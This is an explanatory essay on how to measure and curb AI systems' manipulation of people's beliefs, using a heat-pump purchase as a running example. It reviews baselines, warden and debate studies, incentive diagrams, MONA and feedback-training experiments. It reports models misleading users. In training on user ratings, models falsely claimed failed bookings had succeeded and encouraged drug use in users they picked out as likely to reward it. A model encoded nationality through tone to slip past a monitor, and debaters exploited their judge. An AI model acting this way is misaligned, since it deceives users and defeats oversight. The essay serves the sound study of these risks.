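Tarsney designed semi-ideal conditions to avoid controversial judgments about rationality and values, but someone still has to decide which information is relevant and how much time is adequate. A day may be plenty to consider the running costs of a heat pump but far too little to choose a pension or decide how to vote. Using this baseline also means ranking informed reflection above everything else a person might care about, such as Alice's earlier promise to herself.

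Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for judging an AI system's influence on people whose preferences change. They found that each standard either permitted undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that the system could often do nothing. One standard, which they proposed themselves, would allow a system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This avoids having to pick one version of Bob, but his two versions want opposite things, so the system would not be allowed to act.

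The researchers also point out that one can keep the mathematics of Bob's case and change the story so that the influence seems desirable. The formal description includes only what each version of a person wants, so it isn't always enough to determine which version should count.

Whether the householder's conversation is flagged depends on the baseline. An inspector who took 0.40 as the baseline would flag it, along with almost any useful conversation. Compared with the installer on commission, it looks harmless, and the householder herself may well approve of it while she is at 0.85. Only semi-ideal conditions give a reason to think it misled her. They are also the easiest baseline to defend on a question like hers, because someone who asks whether a heat pump will save money presumably wants the answer the evidence supports. They are harder to defend for tastes in music or television, where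 further information may not favour one preference over another.

### The cost of measuring directly

An inspector could apply Tarsney's definitions directly by recording people's beliefs before and after they used a system, and comparing both with what they endorsed under the best approximation to semi-ideal conditions. She would have to repeat this for many people and questions. Tarsney considers this "not remotely realistic to do at scale" and estimates that testing a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work. If 500 householders each spent an eight-hour day on the evidence about heat pumps, one question would take 4,000 hours. A model that passed the test might still mislead people later, because companies and political campaigns can cheaply adapt it for their own purposes.

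Simulated participants would be cheaper than real ones, but Akbulut and colleagues found that they changed the results. With an AI playing the participant, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of the model's responses when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it wasn't, more than double the rates with real people. If simulated participants change how often a model uses manipulative tactics, they are unlikely to reliably predict what real people would come to believe.

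Another shortcut is to ask the system itself. Tarsney discusses a proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues that users could ask a truthful AI whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. A reliable answer would give an estimate of the semi-ideal baseline without anyone having to do the research. But people who receive an advertisement or a campaign message often can't ask the system anything. People might also trust a capable system so much that they don't think to ask, or it might give an answer that is misleading without being false.

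Tarsney concludes that other AI systems will have to do part of the assessment. They could learn from a limited set of careful measurements on people, which developers would need to collect only about once per generation of AI systems.

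## How strong and widespread AI influence removes the baseline

Tarsney's plan to train AI systems on careful measurements of people works only if those people, and the evidence they study, are reasonably free of the influence being assessed. This is easy to ensure while AI influence is weak and occasional, but gets harder as that influence grows.

### Control groups that AI has already reached

Almost everyone who joins a control group now has some experience of AI. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, surveyed 488 people in the United States before testing a system of warnings on them. More than half used AI daily or almost daily, and only 0.6% never used it. The study recruited people interested in asking AI for advice, so the share who never use it is probably higher in the general population. But even those people talk to neighbours who use AI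 and read articles that AI helped to write.

Suppose AI assistants have raised enthusiasm for heat pumps by 10 points among their users and by 6 points among everyone else, who picked it up second-hand. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of 4 points. If the enthusiasm then spread until it had risen by 9 points among non-users, the same comparison would give an effect of 1 point. A regulator might conclude that AI had become less influential, even though its influence had reached nearly everybody.

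If both groups in a randomised experiment arrive with the same history of AI influence, the difference between them afterwards still correctly measures the effect of one more conversation. It does not include the effect of the AI influence both groups had already received.

### Evidence that comes through the assistant

Suppose the householder does spend a day studying heat pumps, but asks the same assistant to find and summarise the evidence. She ends the day with a credence of 0.80 instead of 0.60. The table applies the divergence measure from the original calculation to both cases.

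| How she studied | Informed credence | Distance before the conversation (0.40) | Distance after it (0.85) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 0.60 | 0.081 | 0.183 | It misled her |
| Through the assistant | 0.80 | 0.335 | 0.009 | It helped her |

The original conversation is the same in both rows. The verdict changes once her informed credence passes about 0.65, so the assistant wouldn't even have to bring her to 0.80.

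Most people who had a day to research heat pumps would probably now spend some of it with an AI assistant, and even those who refused would find pages that AI had written. Tarsney's definition doesn't exclude either kind of influence, because it sets no condition on who wrote the public information or how the person came across it.

The figure of 0.80 might also be the better one, because the assistant may have found good evidence that she would have missed on her own. An inspector who has only the numbers can't tell whether this happened or the assistant slanted both the conversation and the research.

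### Approval after the fact

A system that changes a person can also make them approve of the change, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a technical report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows about the world, describes a version of this problem. The report treats a person who visits a scene and writes up what she finds as a kind of sensor. An AI system that can tamper with a camera might also interfere with her. However, ARC aimed only to handle cases about as straightforward as tampered sensors, and largely set subtle manipulation aside.

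Researchers discussing the report on internet forums have since distinguished judging in foresight from judging in hindsight. If an advertisement made everyone who saw it obsessed with paperclips, they would be delighted afterwards, but they would have rejected that future if it had been forecast to them beforehand.

Asking in advance works in the paperclip case because anyone can see from the forecast that something has gone wrong. A forecast of a society with unfamiliar technologies and customs would be harder to judge. Today's evaluators might not know whether its members were content because life had improved or because something had altered their tastes. The evaluators would be tempted to take the members' word for it, which would mean judging in hindsight again.

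One suggested remedy is to proceed in short steps. People in 2028 would decide whether the people of 2029 were likely to be sound judges of 2030, and so on. People already trust their future selves in much the same way. But the chain protects them only if each year's judges notice when a step goes wrong, and a gradual change could pass every yearly check.

A more radical worry comes from *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay about how to stop advanced AI from manipulating people's desires. It argues that the usual distinction between guidance and manipulation is incoherent because it rests on mistaken intuitions about free will. If so, even a judge whom no AI had ever influenced would have no consistent way to tell them apart. The argument is more damaging for desires than for factual beliefs, because an inspector can compare 0.85 with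 0.60 without a theory of free will.

### Shifts too small to detect

Experiments can miss a small effect unless they include a great many people. The usual formula for the number needed in each of two groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

δ is the shift to be detected, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. In the control group of Smith and colleagues, changes in belief had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. At that standard deviation, detecting a half-point shift takes about 40,000 people per group. Hackenburg and colleagues had 6,923 people in total across their four experiments on expert persuaders. Even a developer who tested every update of an assistant on 5,000 people per group could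 reliably detect only shifts of about 1.4 points or more.

If an assistant moved its users by half a point every week and the shifts lasted, it would move them 26 points in a year, almost twice the effect of the AI conversations in those experiments.

It is unclear whether the weekly shifts would last. In the earlier political experiments, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. If every weekly shift faded at that rate, the total would never rise above about 2.6 points, because old shifts would disappear as fast as new ones arrived. Repetition might slow the fading, and people who act on a new belief may hold it longer. The total after a year of daily use could be anywhere between 2.6 and 26 points, and short experiments can't narrow that range.

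### Arguments that people cannot check

Two assistants could each move the householder from 0.40 to 0.85 with a technical argument about how heat pumps perform in very cold weather. One argument is sound, while the other contains an error that only a specialist would find. She finds both equally convincing and signs the same contract, so a record of effects would be identical in the two cases.

Her informed credence distinguishes the two only if a day of study would expose the error. Often it would, because some engineer has published the correction. But a system with more expertise than any engineer could produce an argument that no published source addresses. Tarsney counts only information available to humanity, so a flaw that only another AI system could find would not affect her informed credence.

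ARC's report describes the same difficulty from the developer's side. A developer wants an AI system to answer questions about what it knows, and rewards the answers that human evaluators judge correct. The system might learn to translate its knowledge into plain answers, or it might learn to predict what the evaluators would believe and answer accordingly. Both strategies earn the same reward on every question the evaluators can check, but they differ on the questions evaluators can't check, where people would most need the truth.

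### Defensive systems and extreme transparency

The most developed reply is that other AI systems could restore the informed view people have lost. These defensive systems, as Tarsney calls them, would comment on individual statements, pointing out what is misleading and adding context, and would track which models and organisations regularly mislead people. A government could require such comments on all AI-generated content, companies could adopt them as an industry standard, or a charity could offer them as a browser plug-in. There is some evidence that commenting on statements is feasible. Tarsney cites 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues in which language models found flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

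Developers could train a defensive system by rewarding comments that move people towards the conclusions others reached after sustained study. Or they could have human evaluators research a question themselves and then score how helpful the comments were. Both methods depend on people who have studied the question. If those people did their research through AI assistants, the defensive system would learn to lead the householder to 0.80.

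Tarsney pairs defensive systems with what he calls extreme transparency. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content would have to disclose which version of which model produced it, the prompt, and the full unedited output. A political campaign could then no longer hide that it had asked for a misleading message, or quote a trustworthy model selectively. He suggests a QR code that gives readers and defensive systems this information. Invisible marks in the text have proved hard to make durable, so he expects enforcement to rely on companies keeping records of what their models wrote, which becomes much harder once many different parties control capable models.

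These disclosures would also help with the problem of AI-supplied evidence, because researchers could use them to find out how much of the public record on heat pumps came from AI. They would help less with an assistant that misleads because of how its developer trained it, since its prompt might contain no instruction to mislead.

AI-mediated research also undermines the follow-up questions that Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of its time should have recognised as too likely to be false. Users could then ask such a system whether a day of research would change their minds, or whether an impartial auditor would call its last answer misleading. But if the householder would do that research through the assistant and end at 0.80, the assistant can truthfully answer, "No, you wouldn't change your mind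 much."

### Whether truth has an advantage

Tarsney thinks defensive systems could protect people even against AI agents more capable than the defenders. He argues that it is generally easier to lead people towards the beliefs they would hold on informed reflection than away from them. An honest adviser can present the information and allow time to think, while a deceiver has to work against the listener's tendencies, keep every new statement consistent with earlier ones, and perhaps keep her from coming across certain facts. Tarsney also points out that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and that even very intelligent people have not been irresistibly persuasive. For example, Plato failed to persuade the Syracusans to adopt his ideal republic, and Einstein failed to talk the world out of nuclear weapons.

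The experiments only partly support this. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people followed Claude far more often when it argued for the right answer, but many of them already knew that answer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well. The point about consistency also applies mainly to lies, because an assistant that misleads the householder with carefully chosen truths has no false story to keep consistent.

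Tarsney concedes that the advantage isn't absolute, because a misaligned system, one with goals that its developers didn't intend, might need only one or two successful deceptions to gain a decisive advantage. He therefore wants defensive systems to also test powerful agents before release, but admits that they have no natural advantage over those agents in this job.

Developers would have to create an information advantage for the defender. They could give the defender full information about the agent while telling the agent as little as possible about the defender, recent events and the people it talks to. The defender could then run the agent through thousands of invented situations, wiping its memory after each. For example, the agent might believe it was talking to a corruptible military officer, and the defender would watch whether it took advantage of him. Tarsney presents this as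 one layer of protection among several, and says developers still have to make AI agents trustworthy in the first place.

### Debate before a human judge

Irving and colleagues proposed a related method in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, including errors the judge would never have found. The householder would hear the best case against a heat pump alongside the assistant's case for one.

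Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant recent test, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

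Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. A conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for one assigned answer, made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but they still did only modestly better than guessing, which would be right half the time on a two-option question. On a related question that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. Groups using weighted votes did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

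Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. When similar judges deliberated in panels, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

Other studies disagree about how much debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it on claims about COVID-19, where many judges had strong prior beliefs, and reports that human judges were 70.1% accurate after a debate. AI judges that imitated particular people reached 78.5%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compares assisted human judges with a tougher alternative, in which people consult a good model that is free to give its best answer. The assistance brought no overall gain in accuracy, and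 the researchers knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten open consultation of a modern frontier model. That standard may be too demanding here, because open consultation works well when the model is honest, and an inspector needs a method for when it may not be.

Any single score for debate matters less than how well debate keeps working as persuaders improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight game. At a fixed gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as that system grew stronger. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who used a weaker AI judge to train debaters. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit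 the judge's weaknesses. The judge's verdict is itself an effect of persuasion, so training debaters to win it brings back the problem debate was meant to solve.

### Warnings during a conversation

Two experiments in 2026 tested ways to protect people during the persuasion itself. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave people a second AI system, the warden, which read their conversation with the first and sent them private notes when it detected manipulation. The warden couldn't block anything or see the other system's private reasoning.

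Each of 120 participants made four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in, after discussing them with an AI adviser. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's interests. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden helped most with the investment decision, where it cut the adviser's success rate by 45 percentage points, and least with hiring, where the 19-point reduction could have been due to chance.

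The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser, which is encouraging for efforts to oversee systems more capable than their overseers. A weak warden also helped in simulations where AI models played the person. Manipulative advisers succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. However, the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did.

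The warden also did harm when the adviser was honest, lowering the share of participants who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it treated ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it treated an honest adviser's interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation. If every wrong decision is equally bad, this warden does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative, because it prevents 35 wrong decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 per 100 honest ones. In the simulations, where the loss with honest advisers was 14.8 points, the threshold was about two in five.

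Smith and colleagues tested an interface called DISARM, which labels manipulative messages. Participants chose one of several topics and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. After the chatbot's third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags showing whether a reply applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the interface and 3.3 points with it.

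These figures show what good warnings could achieve if someone could produce them. The researchers had the chatbot plan its tactics before each reply and took the tags from that plan, which an interface outside the laboratory wouldn't have. They had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone and gave up. Two human annotators agreed only moderately about which tactics were present (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

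The chatbot was also never honest, so the experiment can't show whether the interface helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them distrust any chatbot it is attached to. Participants who saw the warnings rated the chatbot as less reliable, less ethical and even less capable. The researchers also say the warnings may reassure people enough that they stay in a manipulative conversation longer, a risk they call a "protective honeypot".

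### The defender as a persuader

A warden that changes a third of people's decisions with a few short notes is itself a very effective persuader. Participants gave it 3.9 out of 5 for trust, although few were familiar with anything like it. Wachowiak and colleagues leave open whether people responded to its presence, the alarm or the advice. In the simulations, notes with explanations cut the adviser's success by 23 percentage points more than bare warnings did, so the content probably matters.

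If rules target effects, the defender's influence needs the same scrutiny as the assistant's. Suppose a warden defending the householder tells her that the assistant is trying to sell her something, and her credence falls from 0.85 to 0.30. Her distance from the baseline of 0.60 would rise from 0.183 to 0.192, so the warning would leave her slightly worse informed than the sales pitch did. If an honest assistant had brought her to exactly 0.60 and a false alarm sent her back to 0.40, only the warden would have misled her. To work this out, an inspector needs the baseline that the warden was supposed to replace.

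Another problem is that an AI system and the one checking it can share the same errors. In the warden experiment with people, both the adviser and the warden were Google's Gemini models, and in Carro and colleagues' debates both sides were copies of one model. This did little harm when the manipulative system had a hidden goal, since the warden didn't share that goal and could recognise the manipulation. But suppose the assistant overrates heat pumps because its training text does. A warden trained on the same text would have the same bias and give no warning, and both debaters might lack the fact that would settle the matter.

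A defender that shares a source of error with the assistant could miss many more misleading answers. Suppose an assistant misleads people on 10% of questions and a defender misses a fifth of those cases, so 2% get through. If half of the assistant's errors come from a source that the defender shares, and it misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, 6% get through, three times as many. A test on unshared errors alone would not reveal this increase.

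ARC's report suggests a partial remedy for the problem it describes, which is to train several question-answering components in different ways and treat an action as suspect if any one of them reports tampering. Developers could do the same with wardens built by different companies on different training data. ARC cautions that this stops working if developers reward any of the components for raising alarms. Acting on the most suspicious of several wardens would also multiply the false alarms that were already a problem with one warden.

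### Research that would make effects measurable

Measuring slow effects calls for long randomised holdouts, in which a randomly chosen group goes without an assistant, or without one of its features, for a year or more. Waiting greatly reduces the number of people needed. If weekly shifts of half a point added up to 26 points over the year, about 15 people per group would be enough to detect them. If the shifts levelled off at a total of 2.6 points, it would take about 1,450. Opinions also drift over a year for other reasons, so the true numbers would be higher, but probably still well below the 40,000 needed to detect a single week's shift.

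Researchers could reduce second-hand influence by assigning whole towns or schools instead of individuals. Residents of one town tend to resemble each other, so this takes more people, by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people measured in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between towns. With 100 people per town and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 3, so the study would need about 4,300 people in 43 towns instead of 1,450 people. But no town is cut off from national media, and people who lose one assistant may switch to another, so a holdout can measure what a particular product adds but can't recreate a society without AI.

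To estimate the informed baseline, researchers could keep dated archives of evidence they can verify was written by people, and reference groups of people who agree to study questions without AI. They should draw these groups at random from ordinary users, because people who avoid AI by choice probably differ from everyone else. One group could then study heat pumps from the archive and another through an assistant. If the groups ended at 0.60 and 0.80 on average, about 25 people in each would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting the five-point gap that can change the verdict would take about 390 people in each. At eight hours a person, that is more than 6,000 hours of study.

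Such a gap would show an inspector how far her baseline depended on the system under inspection, though not which group was right. She could also use the archive group's answers to train and test defensive systems. For questions like the householder's, the archive would need regular updates because prices and grants change, and each update could let in AI-written material.

Tests with planted falsehoods need no baseline, because the researchers know the answer. The quiz, debate and warden experiments already work roughly this way. In a stricter version, researchers would train an assistant on documents that exaggerate how well a certain heat pump works in winter, then record whether users, wardens or opposing debaters noticed. They could also plant the same error in the warden to measure directly the damage from shared errors.

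Researchers can plant only errors they understand, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a defender could catch the errors in an argument too advanced for any human expert. They could at least use judges who know less than they do, widen that knowledge gap in steps, and record how quickly detection falls.

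## Removing the incentive to influence people

An inspector can look for a flaw in an assistant's reward before anyone uses the assistant. She would read how the developer calculates the reward, work out which effects on people would raise it, and ask for a change if the assistant could get a higher reward by misleading them. She wouldn't need to measure anyone's beliefs or find people and evidence that AI hasn't already influenced.

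Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that AI systems learn in practice. They think incentives are worth changing even if they don't belong in the definition of manipulation, because a system may never learn to manipulate people if doing so doesn't raise its reward.

### From answer to belief to rating

Researchers often analyse incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows a system's decisions, the quantities that training rewards, and the facts about the world that connect them. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different training methods can produce different diagrams. An inspector therefore needs the diagram for the particular assistant she is inspecting.

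Suppose the developer trains the heat pump assistant on users' ratings. The diagram has two paths:

- answer → rating, because the householder gives higher ratings to clear and accurate answers
- answer → belief → rating, because she is happier with the conversation if it leaves her confident of saving money

Nobody has to intend the path through belief. It appears as soon as convinced customers give better ratings than doubtful ones.

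Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable, such as the householder's belief. Take the behaviour that earns the most reward. Then imagine changing the variable to what a different decision would have made it, while leaving everything else as it was. If the expected reward changes, the system has an incentive to control that variable. In symbols, for every optimal way of behaving and some alternative decision d:

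E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

U is the reward, X is the variable, and X_d is the value X would have taken under decision d.

Suppose half the reward comes from the quality of the answer and half from the householder's confidence that a heat pump will save her money.

| Answer | Quality | Her confidence afterwards | Reward | Reward with confidence fixed at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
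| Overselling | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.55 |

Overselling gets a higher reward, so training will favour it. Applying the definition means keeping the overselling answer but giving the householder the 0.60 confidence she would have had after the honest answer. The reward then falls from 0.775 to 0.65, so the assistant has an incentive to control her belief.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive on a variable only if a path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The householder's starting credence affects her rating, but the answer can't change it. Her neighbour might change his mind when she tells him about the conversation, but his opinion doesn't affect her rating. The assistant therefore has no incentive to control either her starting credence or his opinion, although it does influence the neighbour as a side effect.

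The diagram doesn't show whether honesty or overselling earns more. If a less persuasive assistant could raise her confidence only to 0.75 by overselling, it would earn 0.725, less than the 0.75 for honesty. It would still have an incentive to influence her belief, because her rating of the honest answer would rise if she became more confident. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. An inspector who wants to separate helpful from manipulative influence therefore needs the numbers as well as the diagram.

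### Cutting the path through belief

The last column of the table shows one remedy. If the developer scores the householder's confidence at 0.40 whatever the assistant tells her, making her more confident does not raise the assistant's score. The honest answer then earns 0.65 and overselling earns 0.55.

Everitt and colleagues propose a similar change for a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks. A developer could instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, so that changing those tastes would not increase the reward. However, a model trained on ordinary click records might include the effect of earlier posts on the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

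*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this idea into a general method. The developer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily harm it. Political beliefs are one of the paper's examples. Training then counts only the reward that reaches the system along paths that avoid the delicate part. To calculate this reward, the developer replaces the delicate part with an estimate of how it would have developed without the system's influence, or simply with its starting value.

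The paper's example is an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a man is blocking the path, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent trained as if he will always stay on the path takes the long way, because under that assumption pushing him gains nothing. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, so it can still adapt to changes in the delicate part of the world without having a reason to cause them.

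In the householder's case, any fixed number in place of 0.40 would give the honest answer the same lead of 0.10, because quality and confidence contribute separately to the reward. In cases this simple, a developer can avoid the dispute about baselines. A recommender is harder to handle, because the best post to show depends on the user's tastes. The developer has to decide which tastes to assume, which brings back the problem of estimating how those tastes would have changed naturally.

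Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, assuming that people become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it. Accuracy fell only a little, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed people's tastes somewhat, and an accurate one changed them more because it kept showing them the same topics.

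The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say it is hard to prove. They compare a stable but delicate system to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. The householder's beliefs may be less robust. An assistant that learned to write about heat pumps from sales brochures could mislead her without gaining anything.

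The method also has practical and moral drawbacks. Someone has to draw the graph, observe at least some of what people believe, and decide which parts of a person are delicate. When there is a series of decisions, experiments alone can't establish how much reward came through each path, so developers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of remedy as hiding the incentive. The assistant can still change the householder's mind, and that change still affects her real rating, but the training calculation leaves the effect out.

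### Penalties and the tutor

A developer could instead leave the system able to influence people but penalise it for doing so. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did this with a simulated recommender, penalising it for moving users away from their initial and natural tastes.

The heat pump example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.15 times the distance between the householder's final confidence and 0.40. The honest answer moves her confidence by 0.20 and now scores 0.72, while overselling moves it by 0.45 and scores about 0.71. But if a more persuasive version of the assistant could raise her confidence to 0.95, overselling would score about 0.74, more than the honest answer. A much larger penalty would prevent this, though it could also make a vague answer that leaves her at 0.40 score higher than an honest one. Holding her confidence fixed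 in the calculation avoids the need to tune the penalty, because the honest answer then scores higher than overselling however persuasive the assistant becomes.

Both remedies face the objection that some systems are useful only because they change beliefs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. Suppose its reward is the student's test score, which starts at 0.40 and would rise to 0.80 after a good lesson or 0.50 after a poor one. If the developer fixes the student's knowledge at 0.40, both lessons earn 0.40, so training won't favour the good one.

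The developer could instead remove a narrower set of incentives. A tutor's reward can depend on what the student knows about fractions, and not on how much she likes the tutor or how long she stays. Flattery is also less able to raise scores on an independent fractions test than to raise ratings. The same approach might work for the householder if the developer rewarded her ability to answer factual questions about running costs, and not her enthusiasm for buying. It works less well for advice on politics or careers, where there may be no agreed test of what the person should have learned.

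So an inspector can't treat every incentive to influence beliefs as a fault. She has to determine which beliefs the reward depends on and whether the system could increase the reward by misleading someone.

### Shorter horizons and MONA

An assistant that advised the householder for months could also get more reward by planning ahead. In October it might dwell on gas prices until she became anxious, so that in January she would welcome a recommendation to buy. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, normally maximises the total reward over a sequence of steps. A good rating in January would therefore reinforce the messages from October.

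Training on immediate rewards alone would prevent this but might leave the assistant unable to plan at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *MONA*, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises the sum of the immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing the outcome. The assistant can still learn to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand. The researchers use a causal influence diagram to prove that ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA creates one only for the current step.

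One of their three experiments involved loan applications. A Gemini model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and they used a second model to penalise any mention of it. With ordinary training, the first model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raising doubts about identical figures for an English applicant. The second model detected almost none of this. With MONA, the first model made about the best decisions possible without knowing nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

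The researchers then based the approval on what a separate, unchanging model decided after reading the summary. The slanted summaries returned, even with MONA, because the writer could earn approval by swaying the reader. Rewarding an assistant when the householder signs a contract would create the same problem.

MONA also doesn't prevent the original overselling answer, because that answer earns its reward within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't fix sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and that a system would still have an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval. A system trained this way might also miss good strategies that people don't understand. The researchers see MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones, because they think current systems can do only limited harm.

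Platforms also have reasons to prefer long horizons. Carroll and colleagues report that large platforms have considered optimising long-term measures of user satisfaction, partly because rewarding immediate clicks encourages clickbait. Shortening the horizon to prevent slow manipulation may therefore increase quick manipulation such as clickbait.

### Whether models learn what training rewards

An incentive matters only if systems tend to act on it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

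Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, a tool failed without the user seeing it, and users rated the model poorly when it admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

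In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to pick out those users from clues in their background descriptions and encourage them, for example in drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible. An average over all users would hardly show this behaviour. If a model behaved badly in 80% of conversations with such users, the overall rate would be only 1.6%.

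Attempts to suppress the behaviour without removing the incentive had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, it stopped the false claims of success but led the model to talk people out of booking instead. A causal diagram would have shown that the model received more reward when users didn't learn of the failed booking, and that the filter blocked only one way of keeping it from them.

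Simulated users may be easier to game than real ones, and Williams and colleagues describe their advice setting as unrealistic. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps but found no clear increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether longer horizons are dangerous.

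In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Results from standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The episode shows that the problem in the simulations can reach a product used by millions of people, but OpenAI had made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

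Competition can create similar pressures. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages most of the audience preferred and, in one version, also to predict the audience's comments.

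They used GPT-4o to check the results for five kinds of harmful content. Such content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, but the increases were often small in absolute terms. For example, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to at most 2.60%. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts became more popular.

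The link between winning and misleading is also weaker than the summary of the results suggests. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but won hardly any more customers. Some of these changes may therefore be by-products of training that the reward doesn't explain. The sales training did carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%).

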